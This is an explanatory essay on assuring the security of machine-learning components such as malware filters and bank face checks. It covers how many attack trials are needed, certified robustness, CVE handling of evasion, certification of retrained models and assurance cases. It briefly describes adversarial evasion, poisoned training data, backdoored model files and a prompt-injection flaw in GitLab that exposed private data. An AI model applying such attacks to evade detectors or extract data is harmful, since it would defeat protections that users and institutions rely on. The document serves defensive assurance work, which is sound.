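|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
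| 585 | 0.51% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A vendor whose product stopped all of 100 attacks can therefore claim only that the success rate is below 3%. The bank that allowed ten attempts at its face check needed a success rate of no more than about 0.51%. Showing this takes about 585 trials of each type of fake, with none accepted. Limiting customers to three attempts raised the tolerable rate to 1.7%, which reduces the number of trials needed to about 175. FIDO's 150 presentations per type would fall slightly short of that, even if the product rejected every one.

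If one attack succeeds, testers need about 930 trials instead of 585 to support the 0.51% figure. They should decide before the test how many successful attacks they will allow, because testers who keep going until the results look good enough will pass some products by luck.

Good products can also fail by chance. A product that accepts 0.1% of fakes, a fifth of the bank's limit, has a 44% chance of accepting at least one in 585 trials. A vendor may reasonably ask for a longer test that allows a few accepted fakes, and the parties should agree on who pays for it.

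For the email gateway, the requirement was a failure rate below 10% with 90% confidence. Replacing 0.05 with 0.10 in the formula gives 22 malicious files if the testers allow no successful evasions, or 38 if they allow one. The requirement allows one working day per file, so one tester would need between one and two months. An adaptive test takes far more work per trial than showing a camera a printed photograph, so if a contract demands a very low failure rate against adaptive attacks, verifying that rate may be unaffordable.

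All these figures assume independent trials, but testers can easily count trials that aren't independent. Sending the same file to the same model 585 times counts as one trial. FIDO's 150 presentations use only 15 different fakes of each type. If a given fake either always works or never does, they amount to 15 trials, and if none works, the upper limit is 18% instead of 2%. A better test for the bank would use many more masks and present each one only a few times.

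### Attacks outside the sample

The upper limit also applies only to the kind of attack the testers sampled. If they draw 585 fakes at random from the paper masks that a certain recipe produces, the limit does not cover silicone masks, or a paper mask made by someone who has discovered which part of the face the product ignores.

Running more trials does not correct for a poor choice of attacks. In the study of twelve defences, the fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against some defences, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Repeating the fixed attacks ten thousand times would have given a very precise estimate of 1%, but the confidence interval would not have included the error caused by the choice of attacks.

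An adaptive test avoids part of the problem because the testers look for the best attack they can. The arithmetic then describes how often this team succeeds on files of this kind. But the team is a sample of one, and another team might think of a different attack. Two independent teams that report separately give some idea of how much results vary between teams. If the second team quickly finds a method that the first missed, there are probably others that both missed.

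### A guarantee from random noise

To certify robustness, the developer proves that no input change within a stated bound can alter the model's answer, instead of trying attacks. Some methods trace every possible small change through the network layer by layer, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to apply such formal methods to neural networks. These methods need a great deal of computation for large models. Randomised smoothing scales better, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used it to certify classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

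The method takes a picture, makes many copies and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier labels all the copies, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. From the count, the developer calculates *p*, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. If *p* is above one half, no change to the picture smaller than

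R = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Its value at 0.99 is about 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity stays below 2.33 standard deviations above its average 99% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, R is therefore about 1.16.

R measures the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 covers changing any 1,000 pixel values by up to 9 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

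The proof rests on the fact that a small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is flat and lies directly across the direction of the shift. A change δ then lowers the probability of the original label from *p* to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). The proof assumes nothing else about the classifier, so the guarantee holds for a network of any design. It also holds against an attacker who knows every parameter and has unlimited computing power.

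The guarantee is still partly statistical, because nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues labelled 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. Even if all *n* copies get the same label, the developer can claim only that *p* is at least 0.001^(1/*n*). This is the clean-trials formula rearranged, with a stricter confidence level. With 100,000 copies, the developer can claim a radius of at most about 3.8σ, however robust the model is.

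More noise gives a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Correct answer with a guarantee at this radius | Correct answer on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

In 2019, certifying one picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card, while getting an ordinary answer from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. A vendor could certify a sample of pictures before release and use the quick method in operation. The quick method gives no answer when the vote across the copies is too close, and an attacker may be able to cause this often. The surrounding system therefore needs a rule for missing answers, as it does when a language model refuses to examine a file.

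### A guarantee in bytes

A pixel radius is of little use for malware, since an attacker can insert and delete bytes and has no reason to keep changes faint. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures changes by edit distance, the smallest number of byte insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one file into the other.

Their method replaces noise with deletion. It makes thousands of copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with a fixed probability *q*, lets an ordinary malware detector judge what remains, and takes the majority verdict. The developer trains the detector on such fragments, because a normal detector would do badly on them. If μ is a lower bound on the probability of the majority verdict, and the two verdicts have equal thresholds, the number of edits that cannot change the result is

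r = log(1.5 − μ) / log *q*, rounded down

With *q* = 99.5% and μ = 0.99, this gives 134 bytes. If every copy agreed, it would give 138. The limit is easiest to explain for inserted or replaced bytes. Deletion removes all *r* of the attacker's bytes from a copy with probability *q*^*r*, and such a copy looks exactly like one made from the original file. At 138 bytes, this probability is just over one half, so these copies alone can still form a majority.

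With 99.5% of each file deleted, accuracy on a public collection of Windows programs fell only from 98.9% to 96.5%, and 91% of the test files got a correct verdict that no edit of up to 128 bytes could change. On a second collection, from the file-scanning service VirusTotal, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% with *q* at 99%, and the typical guarantee covered only 68 bytes. Deleting most of the input also requires long files. Magika reads 1,536 bytes, and deleting 99.5% of them would leave about eight.

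The developer can shift protection towards the inputs that attackers are most likely to manipulate. Few people gain from making a harmless program look malicious, so Huang and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to favour malicious files. The typical guarantee for these files rose to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy.

Byte changes correspond much better than pixel changes to what a malware author does, but 128 bytes is still very little. Huang and colleagues compared the radius with published attacks. Two that alter a program's header typically stay within it. Others change from tens of kilobytes to several megabytes, so the guarantee does not cover them. The smoothed detector still resisted four of the six attacks tested better than the ordinary detector did, including some that went far beyond the guaranteed radius. That extra resistance was measured in tests, not proven, so a new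 attack could overcome it.

The guarantee also takes computing time. Certifying about 28,000 test files from VirusTotal took 500 hours, or about a minute per file. The ordinary detector classified all of them in four minutes. The certification program was not optimised, but even a much faster version would probably be too slow to certify every attachment on a busy mail service.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

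Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. One of them, Benjamin Rubinstein, had also worked on RS-Del, so the criticism comes from within the field.

Their central point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, not whether the current answer is right. Their example is a classifier that returns the same label for everything with a probability of 0.75. It would receive a certificate for every input, although it is useless. An attacker's input can also have a certificate. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius within which the wrong answer is guaranteed to stay the same. A certificate for an incoming file therefore does not show that nobody has tampered with the file.

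The measure of distance is a further problem, because a barely visible change can still count as a large one. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Changing each value by one step out of 255 would be invisible, but the total change would have a size of 1.52, which a guarantee up to 1.16 does not cover.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to look for a weakness, so only trusted people should have access to them. They worry more broadly about "security theater", because a manager who hears that a model is "certified" may drop other protections.

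The argument for certificates starts from the history of broken defences. Empirical testing cannot rule out a better attack, however many testers take part. A certificate rules out every successful attack within its bound, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker who really has to stay within the certified bound.

The objection about wrong answers is weaker for testing than for live use. Before release, the developer has files whose true nature is known and can count only those with a verdict that is both correct and certified. Huang and colleagues arrived at 91% this way. If a malicious program is in that group, a criminal who edits up to 128 bytes of it will fail to get it past the filter. In live use, the filter receives only the edited file, not the original, so a certificate calculated then does not give the same guarantee. Reports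 can resolve much of the dispute by stating which file the certificate belongs to.

Defenders of certificates can also reply that partial protection is better than none. It rules out the smallest changes and forces the attacker to make larger ones, which other checks may detect. Cullen and colleagues agree that an improvement short of complete security still has value, but they doubt that users will understand the limits. That objection concerns how vendors present certificates, and a vendor can answer it by stating the bound in plain units, such as the bytes used in RS-Del.

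The 91% figure is an average over files, which is a harder problem because a criminal with several malicious programs can try them all and use one from the remaining 9%. These certificates also don't cover poisoned training data or any part of the system outside the model. At present they are a useful addition for small, well-defined changes but a poor basis for calling a product secure. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reaches a similar judgement about image models, noting that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see.

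### Which claim each kind of evidence can carry

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of known attacks | A retrained model still stops these attacks | Anything new |
| Clean random trials of one attack class | The success rate for this class is below a stated limit | Other classes, and cleverer attacks of the same class |
| Adaptive attack by independent testers | These testers, with this access and budget, succeeded this often | More skilled testers or a larger budget |
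| Open competition | Weaknesses exist, and some products have more than others | How often a particular criminal would succeed |
| Certificates on labelled test files | For a stated share of such files, no change within the bound alters a correct answer | Larger or different changes, and the rest of the system |
| One repeatable successful attack | A claim that no such method exists is false | How many criminals will find it |

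The email gateway's requirement lets testers change a file as much as they like, as long as it still works. Neither a certificate for 128 bytes nor a replay of old attacks can show that the gateway meets this requirement, so the vendor needs the adaptive test. An honest result might read: "Two independent testers, who knew the design but not the parameters, had one working day and 500 submissions for each of 38 malicious files. They got a working version of one file delivered." A buyer can compare each detail of that result with the threat model, which is impossible with "resistant to adversarial attacks".

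## How assurance for a learned component differs from assurance for conventional software

An attack test shows how a product performed against particular testers over a few days or weeks. Software assurance combines such results with evidence about the specification, the design, the code and how the vendor handles faults. All these kinds of evidence are still useful when part of the product is a learned model, but some are much weaker than they are for conventional software.

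| Step | What carries over | What breaks | What replaces or supplements it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The security rule, the threat model, behaviour on failure | No complete definition of "malicious" exists | Labelled examples and measured limits |
| Design review | Tracing data, permissions and fallbacks | Reviewers cannot predict the model's mistakes from its design | Assuming that an attacker controls the model's answer |
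| Code review | Review of the software that trains and runs the model | No faulty line explains a misjudged file | Review of data, labels and training settings |
| Testing | Pass-or-fail tests of the surrounding software | A correct answer says little about similar inputs | Attack tests with a budget and a confidence level |
| Certification | Examination by outsiders | The vendor replaces the certified version | Checks on the update process and on sampled versions |
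| Vulnerability handling | Reporting channels, deadlines, notices to customers | A miss may be a flaw or an expected error | A written rule for telling them apart |
| Patching | Signed releases, gradual rollout, rollback | Retraining can repair one error and create another | Comparison of old and new versions on the same attacks |

### Specification and design review

Developers can completely specify a password check, which lets the user in if the password is correct and refuses otherwise, but they cannot do this for a malware filter. The same remote-control program may be legitimate on the computer of someone who asked for technical support and malicious on the computer of a fraud victim. In a face check, there is a correct answer to whether two images show the same person, but no one can express it as a rule about pixels. Developers use labelled examples instead, which specify the correct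 output only for the inputs they include. The model's output for any other input depends on what it happened to learn.

Requirements for the software around the model can still be exact. If a bank allows three attempts at a face check, a programmer can enforce the limit with a counter that any reviewer can verify. It is therefore better to move as much of the security rule as possible from the model into ordinary code.

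Design review needs only one major change for a learned model. Reviewers should ask what happens if an attacker can choose the model's answer, where they would normally ask what happens if a component fails. They can do this without understanding the model's inner workings, but it helps to know what data the model learned from and where it performs badly. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews research on how often developers document this information. In one study, fewer than half of the models had a model card (a standard summary of a model's purpose, data and limits), and fewer than a fifth of the cards had a completed section on risks and limitations. Appel proposes adding a security section to such documents, which would help reviewers only if developers completed it more often than they complete the risks section.

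### Code review without a faulty line

Programmers can usually trace a fault in conventional software to a few lines of code. When Magika, Gmail's file-type model, misclassifies an altered PDF as a Windows program, the code may be working as intended. The error comes from the combined effect of many parameters, none of which is wrong on its own.

Code review is still necessary because ordinary software trains and runs the model. *Summoning Demons*, a study of exploitable bugs in machine-learning software, points out that attacks on this software can be more powerful than manipulated inputs. A memory error could let an attacker corrupt all the data the model is working on, including other people's inputs. A bug in the code that calculates or reduces the training error could skew what the model learns. Security testers mostly look for bugs that let an attacker take over a computer, so reviewers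 of this software should also look for bugs that only change a result.

Training data plays part of the role of source code, since developers change a model's behaviour largely by changing its data. Some controls on source code therefore carry over, such as recording who changed what, requiring approval and keeping old versions. But a reviewer who can read a 500-line change to a program can't read 500,000 labelled messages. If 500 of those messages are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and any it does contain may look harmless.

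It is also hard to predict how a change in the data will affect the model. Even training twice on the same data can produce models that make different mistakes, because training usually starts from random values, whereas building a program twice from the same source code normally gives the same behaviour.

### Testing and retraining

Testers of conventional software save work by testing only a few values from each range that the code treats alike. If a payment form accepts £50 and £51, and the code contains no special rule for amounts between them, it will accept £50.50. Nobody knows the corresponding ranges for a neural network, and changing 13 bytes of a file was usually enough to change Magika's answer. Testers also often report the share of code lines that their tests have run, but this is not a meaningful measure of thoroughness for a neural network, because a single file can run practically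 every line of its code.

Patching is the hardest step to carry over from conventional software to a learned component. A conventional patch typically changes a small part of a program, and programmers can look up what else depends on that part. These patches sometimes cause new faults too, but retraining usually changes most of a model's parameters, so its side effects can appear anywhere in the model's behaviour.

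Suppose a vendor tests an old and a new version of a malware filter on the same 2,000 disguised files. The old version misses 60 and the new one misses 50. A file-by-file comparison may show that the new version catches 45 of the 60 but misses 35 that the old one caught. Researchers call these new errors negative flips. Criminals can exploit them by keeping old files and trying them again after every update. A requirement should therefore limit negative flips as well as the total number of misses.

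A vendor can avoid most negative flips by leaving the model unchanged and adding a fixed rule for each new attack. This works well for individual files, but the rules accumulate, each can cause false alarms, and a slightly different file may get past them. Zhang and colleagues argue that isolated measures and patches after release cannot adequately deal with the weaknesses of learned models, and that security work has to cover a model's whole life.

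### When an evasion counts as a vulnerability

Vendors and buyers use two public catalogues to discuss software faults. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual vulnerabilities in particular products, each with its own number.

Evasion has had an entry in MITRE's CWE list since 2018. *CWE-1039* describes a product that uses machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise images, sound or other complex data, but "does not properly detect or handle" inputs built to mislead it. The entry does not define "properly". Every model misjudges some inputs, so either the entry applies to every product with a model or someone has to decide how much resistance is adequate.

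The CWE-1039 entry also has no more specific types beneath it, so a developer who learns that a product has this weakness knows that recognition went wrong but not what to change. MITRE suggests that the lack of subtypes might reflect a lack of research on classifying such weaknesses, and asks people to use the entry only after careful review. The listed detection methods are monitoring a model's performance and inputs and comparing several models, and none involves reading code.

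In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, published a vulnerability note about a whole family of algorithms: neural networks trained by gradient descent, the usual training method. According to the note, an attacker who can interact with such a model can always fool it. In known cases, this took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. CERT/CC notified no vendors, because the note concerned no particular product, and knew of no specific practical solution.

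According to the note's formal definition, an attacker can change a model's answer by altering the input by less than "some arbitrary" limit. This is false if it means any limit, however small, because the answer stays the same in at least a small region around any input that isn't exactly on the boundary between two answers. The note's general warning is still sound, since that region is often too small to stop an attacker.

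CERT/CC and MITRE also disagree about remedies. MITRE's list includes transforming the input and defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the probabilities calculated by the first. CERT/CC writes that preprocessing the input or obscuring the gradient does not work if the attacker knows about the defence. The long series of broken defences supports CERT/CC's view. Gmail's secret-keyed scrambling is a partial exception, because it hindered transfer attacks even when the attackers knew the method but not the key. CERT/CC recommends adversarial training, which makes attacks harder without guaranteeing safety, together with ordinary layers of protection.

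#### Current CVE practice

Numbering authorities assign CVE numbers, and many of them are vendors that assign them to vulnerabilities in their own products. Notes from a CVE Program workshop (2024) list technology-neutral assignment among the three biggest changes in that year's rules, and comment that it opens assignment to cloud, AI and any other technology. The current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, forbid authorities from deciding whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology, and name machine learning as an example.

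The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) state that the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability, so a malware filter's failure to detect a new file normally gets no CVE number. Exceptions include a detection technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific vulnerability in how a product implements the technique.

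Other rules leave room for judgement. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, the authorities should agree. If an authority can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign a number. Physical attacks should count only if the product has a feature, claim or policy that protects against them. If showing a mask to a camera is a physical attack, a supplier that advertises protection against masks will find it harder to dismiss a mask that defeats its product.

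Microsoft assigned a CVE number to a case of this kind in Windows Hello, the biometric login in Windows. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-26644*, inadequate handling of adversarial inputs allowed an attacker to impersonate a user locally. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-26644* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a medium severity of 5.1 and lists the Windows versions that need the update, as it would for any other fault. The description does not state whether Microsoft retrained a model, changed a threshold or added another check. An administrator can install the update without knowing this, but an assurance assessor would need to know it to judge whether a similar attack might still work.

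Such records are rare. An unofficial copy of the list, cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039*, showed only three CVE numbers under this weakness in 2026. The label also doesn't reliably identify learned models. Another vulnerability database's page, GCVE's *CWE-1039*, includes a bypass of Cisco's Snort detection engine, which is best known for matching network traffic against written rules. Counting attacks on models therefore requires sorting the records separately. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025, separating adversarial attacks from problems in the AI supply chain.

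Prompt injection fits the system for recording vulnerabilities better when it exposes data in a particular application. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software-development platform GitLab that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue through prompt injection. The record lists GitLab and the affected versions but does not name the underlying language model.

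Official guidance has been slow to arrive. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that a working group was drafting a document on AI vulnerabilities in January 2025 and had a draft playbook by October. The draft covered prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than in models. It does not appear to have published the playbook since.

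#### Is the model or the application at fault?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends that emphasis. It proposes two tests for giving a model a CVE number. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem must be particular to that model, so that a number helps users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks evasion almost always fails both tests, because a misled model is still computing what its parameters specify. A model deliberately poisoned to contain a backdoor may be an exception, since users can identify and remove that file.

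NVIDIA compares evasion to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the application passes it to the database. The fault lies in the application, because the database works as designed. The comparison is helpful for access control and query limits, but less so for fixing the weakness itself. A developer can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, while an application that uses a face-recognition model has no equally complete fix for a good mask. If nobody records the weakness against the model, every company that uses the model may have to discover it independently.

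Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards within trusted frameworks such as CVE. Other reporting schemes do not currently meet this need. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on disclosing AI vulnerabilities, finds that most schemes for reporting AI problems do not focus on security. It also finds that the AI Act's incident reporting for certain general-purpose models describes incidents by the harm they cause, not the security weakness behind them.

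For a contract, the parties can write a rule of their own.

| Finding | Classification | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A malware filter misses one new file | Expected error | Block the file and consider it for training |
| The same added text gets most malicious files past the filter | Vulnerability | Notify customers and fix it by a deadline |
| A language model refuses to answer, and the software lets the file through | Vulnerability in the surrounding software | Release an ordinary patch |
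| A mask passes a face check once but not again | Expected error, if the overall rate is within the limit | Record it and check the rate |
| The same mask passes repeatedly | Vulnerability | Suspend the check for affected customers |
| A model file contains a backdoor | Vulnerability | Withdraw the file and investigate its source |

The parties need to define "most" as a number. They might agree to have testers apply the method to 20 malicious files that the filter normally stops, and to count the method as a vulnerability if more than ten get through. This rule separates a weakness that a criminal can reuse from the isolated misses that every filter has.

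A contract is especially important for a model that a bank or airport has built for itself. The CVE rules advise against assigning CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available, so nobody outside the organisation may learn of the model's weaknesses.

### Certifying a detector that keeps changing

A Common Criteria certificate applies to a named version of a product in a stated configuration. This suits a smartcard that stays the same for years. But a malware filter faces new files every day, so if the vendor kept the certified version unchanged, the filter would become less and less useful while its certificate stayed valid.

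Under the Common Criteria, a developer who changes a certified product writes an analysis of the changes, and the certification body extends the certificate if their effect on security is minor. A major change requires a new evaluation. Retraining does not fit either category well. The retrained component may have the same code, size and purpose as the old one, but any of the verdicts that make up its security function may be different.

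An evaluation can avoid the problem by treating the model as data that the product downloads, like the signature file of an older antivirus program. The certificate then covers how the product obtains, checks and uses the model, which is worthwhile because an attacker who can replace the model controls the verdicts. But the certificate does not support any claim about how well the product detects malware.

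Some schemes also examine the update process. Common Criteria evaluators can assess a developer's procedures for recording flaws, correcting them and distributing the corrections, although none of the standard assurance levels requires this. EUCC, the EU certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, lets a developer include a patch process in the certification. The developer can then apply certain patches, such as minor changes defined in advance and fixes for critical vulnerabilities, without waiting for a full re-evaluation. A developer could try to define retraining as a minor change, but would have to show that a new model cannot do much worse than the old one.

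The closest existing arrangement for learned models comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a "predetermined change control plan" with a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. A similar plan for a malware filter could fix the permitted data sources, the type of model, the release tests and the conditions for withdrawing a version. However, attackers study each update to a filter to find ways around it, which is not normally a problem for medical devices. The release tests would therefore need a constant supply of new attacks, and the plan would have to specify who provides them.

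Even a good process can produce a bad model, and testing a small random sample of released versions gives limited protection against this. If a vendor releases a new version every week and five of the year's 52 are bad, a certifier who tests four at random has about a 66% chance of missing all five. It is more realistic to run an automated test on every version and a full test on a few. The certificate should state findings about the process separately from findings about individual versions.

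### An assurance case for the bank's face check

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a security claim to its evidence. It breaks the claim into smaller ones until tests, records or reviews can support each of them. The bank that lets customers regain access with a selfie and an identity document can make this claim:

"A fraudster with a stolen identity document and public pictures of the victim has at most a 5% chance of taking over a targeted account through the remote check, within the agreed attack budget."

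The evidence below is illustrative, and the last column records what it leaves open.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers how fraudsters attack | Review by fraud staff of 12 months of cases | Cases whose cause nobody found; new methods |
| The check accepts at most 1.7% of fakes of each type | An independent laboratory shows it 180 different fakes of each type, and it accepts none | Types outside the test; better versions of the same types |
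| Camera injection does not work reliably | Two specialists find no repeatable method in 20 days | Another team might find one; phone software changes |
| A fraudster gets three attempts, and the fallback is no easier | Tests of the counter; trial calls to employees by testers posing as customers | Employees may be less careful with a persuasive caller |
| The model in use is the one that passed, and its data are sound | Signed files, release records, a trial removal of one data source | Poisoned examples from a trusted source |
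| The bank notices when a sub-claim stops being true | Practice attacks on the live service; monthly fraud review | Frauds that nobody reports |

The bank can use these doubts to work out what better evidence would cost. At $300 of materials each, 180 silicone masks cost $54,000. If the bank pays for only 60 and the check accepts none, the upper limit on the acceptance rate rises from about 1.7% to 4.9%. A fraudster with three different masks would then have up to a 14% chance of getting in. The smaller test doesn't support the original 5% claim for silicone masks, so the bank should buy more masks, add another check or change the claim to 14%.

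An assurance case for conventional software would have the same form and would also contain doubts about unknown attacks and careless employees. The main difference is in the second row, where developers of conventional software could often add evidence from the code about why the component rejects bad inputs. For a face-recognition model, the bank has only test results, which are valid only for the model version and kinds of fake tested. If either changes, the bank has to reconsider that row, even if everything else stays the same.

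Assurance cases can also mislead, because the people who build them want the claim to succeed and a tidy table can make weak evidence look stronger. Someone outside the project should therefore try to refute each sub-claim. If reviewers are 95% sure of each of the six sub-claims, and their doubts are independent, they should be only 74% sure that all six hold.

### Assurance in operation

Every piece of evidence in the table needs a condition that makes it expire. The bank's requirement already includes a retest when the model or threshold changes, when a new kind of fake appears, or after a fixed period. It should add events outside the product, such as a leak of the model file or the publication of an attack on the public model that the vendor built on. Evidence about conventional software ages in a similar way, and the CVE rules give the example of cryptographic algorithms that faster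 computers have made insecure.

Retests lose value if the vendor has already seen the attacks, so the laboratory should keep a private collection of fakes and recordings. It can report how many of each type were accepted without revealing which ones. The vendor can still learn something from these totals over many releases, so the laboratory should regularly replace part of the collection. If it gives the vendor a fake to investigate a failure, it moves that fake to the set used for checking old attacks. Recordings allow quick tests of every new model, but they bypass the camera, so the laboratory must also repeat some tests with physical fakes.

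Before a new model makes decisions, the bank can run it alongside the old one for a week or two and compare their answers. This shows whether the new model would reject more genuine customers, but it is a weak test of resistance to attacks because real attacks may be too rare. The bank should release the model to a small share of customers first and keep the previous version ready, along with its threshold and the software that prepares its input.

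Restoring the previous version also brings back the weakness that the update was meant to fix. If the bank has to do this, employees should temporarily handle the cases that the weakness affects. Only authorised staff should be able to restore an old version, because an attacker who knows how to fool it would benefit from forcing its return.

#### Noticing attacks that the model misses

MITRE suggests watching for sudden drops in accuracy and checking whether inputs resemble the training data. These checks can reveal clumsy attacks, but the bank can measure accuracy only where it knows the right answer, and a good fake can pass the input check because it looks like an ordinary customer. Slow changes are harder to notice, and Zhang and colleagues list exploiting drift, the gradual change in a model's inputs, as a threat to learned systems.

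The bank therefore needs information that does not come from the model. It can notify customers through their old contact details after each recovery, delay large payments for a day, and look for devices used to recover several accounts. Testers can also periodically attack the live service, using accounts opened for the purpose, to check whether the alarms work and staff respond properly.

A random review can find no fraud even when hundreds of cases exist. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 recoveries a year and employees re-examine 1,000 at random, using evidence reliable enough to expose any fraud. If they find none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fraud rate is about 0.3%, which allows for roughly 300 frauds a year. Reviews of suspicious cases will find more fraud for the same effort, but the bank can't use them to calculate a rate for all recoveries.

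Two separate sources of information allow a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose customer complaints reveal 40 fraudulent recoveries, an analysis of devices reveals 30, and 20 appear in both lists. The device analysis found half of the frauds that customers reported. If it also found half of all frauds, the total is 60:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The bank knows about 50 of them, so it has probably missed around ten. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. It assumes that the two sources are independent. If both tend to find the same careless fraudsters, the true total is higher, so the bank should treat the estimate as a minimum.

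### One more unreliable component?

One argument for treating a learned model as an ordinary component is that security engineers have always worked with unreliable parts. Guards get tired, users choose bad passwords, and conventional software has undiscovered faults. Engineers respond by limiting what each part can do, adding independent checks and planning for failure. CERT/CC writes that a machine-learning tool "is not different from other software" in its need for surrounding protection.

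The known attacks strongly support this position. Many tricks against AI scanners would achieve little if the surrounding software removed comments and treated a refusal as an alarm. The Common Criteria already rates resistance by the effort an attack requires, and Microsoft could handle the Windows Hello flaw through its normal update process. The bank might also stop more fraud by spending money on attempt limits and employee training than on a special assurance programme for AI.

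Those who want new kinds of evidence reply that engineers can plan around an unreliable part only if they know how it fails. A learned model's failure rate depends on the attacker, and rates that were almost zero against fixed attacks have risen above 90% once testers adapted their attacks. A second model may fail on the same inputs, so it may not be the independent check that the design assumes. Conventional exploits also work against every copy of a product, but programmers can often find the cause and show that a patch removes it. After retraining a model, developers can show only that the attacks they tested no longer work.

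Practitioners may also overestimate the ordinary methods. Appel cites research finding that they distinguish too little between the security of learned models and general IT security, which can make established measures seem more effective than they are. In one interview study, almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned. A team unaware of these attacks could complete every step of conventional assurance without checking the training data or attempting an evasion attack.

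Both sides accept layers of protection, attack tests and signed updates, but they disagree about whether the security claim should depend on the model's resistance to attack. A designer can check whether it does by assuming that attackers always get the answer they want from the model. If the system still meets its claim, conventional assurance is enough, and the model's resistance is extra protection. For example, a model that ranks payments for review passes this test if fixed rules already keep possible losses within the bank's limit.

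The bank's face check fails the test because, if fraudsters could always fool it, anyone with a stolen document would get into the targeted account and the 5% claim would be false. The bank therefore needs either evidence of the model's resistance, with all the doubts in the assurance case, or a second proof of identity strong enough to support the claim on its own. Supporters of the ordinary approach would choose the second proof. That may mean a visit to a branch or a letter to the customer's home, which costs the bank money and leaves customers who have lost their phones without access for longer.
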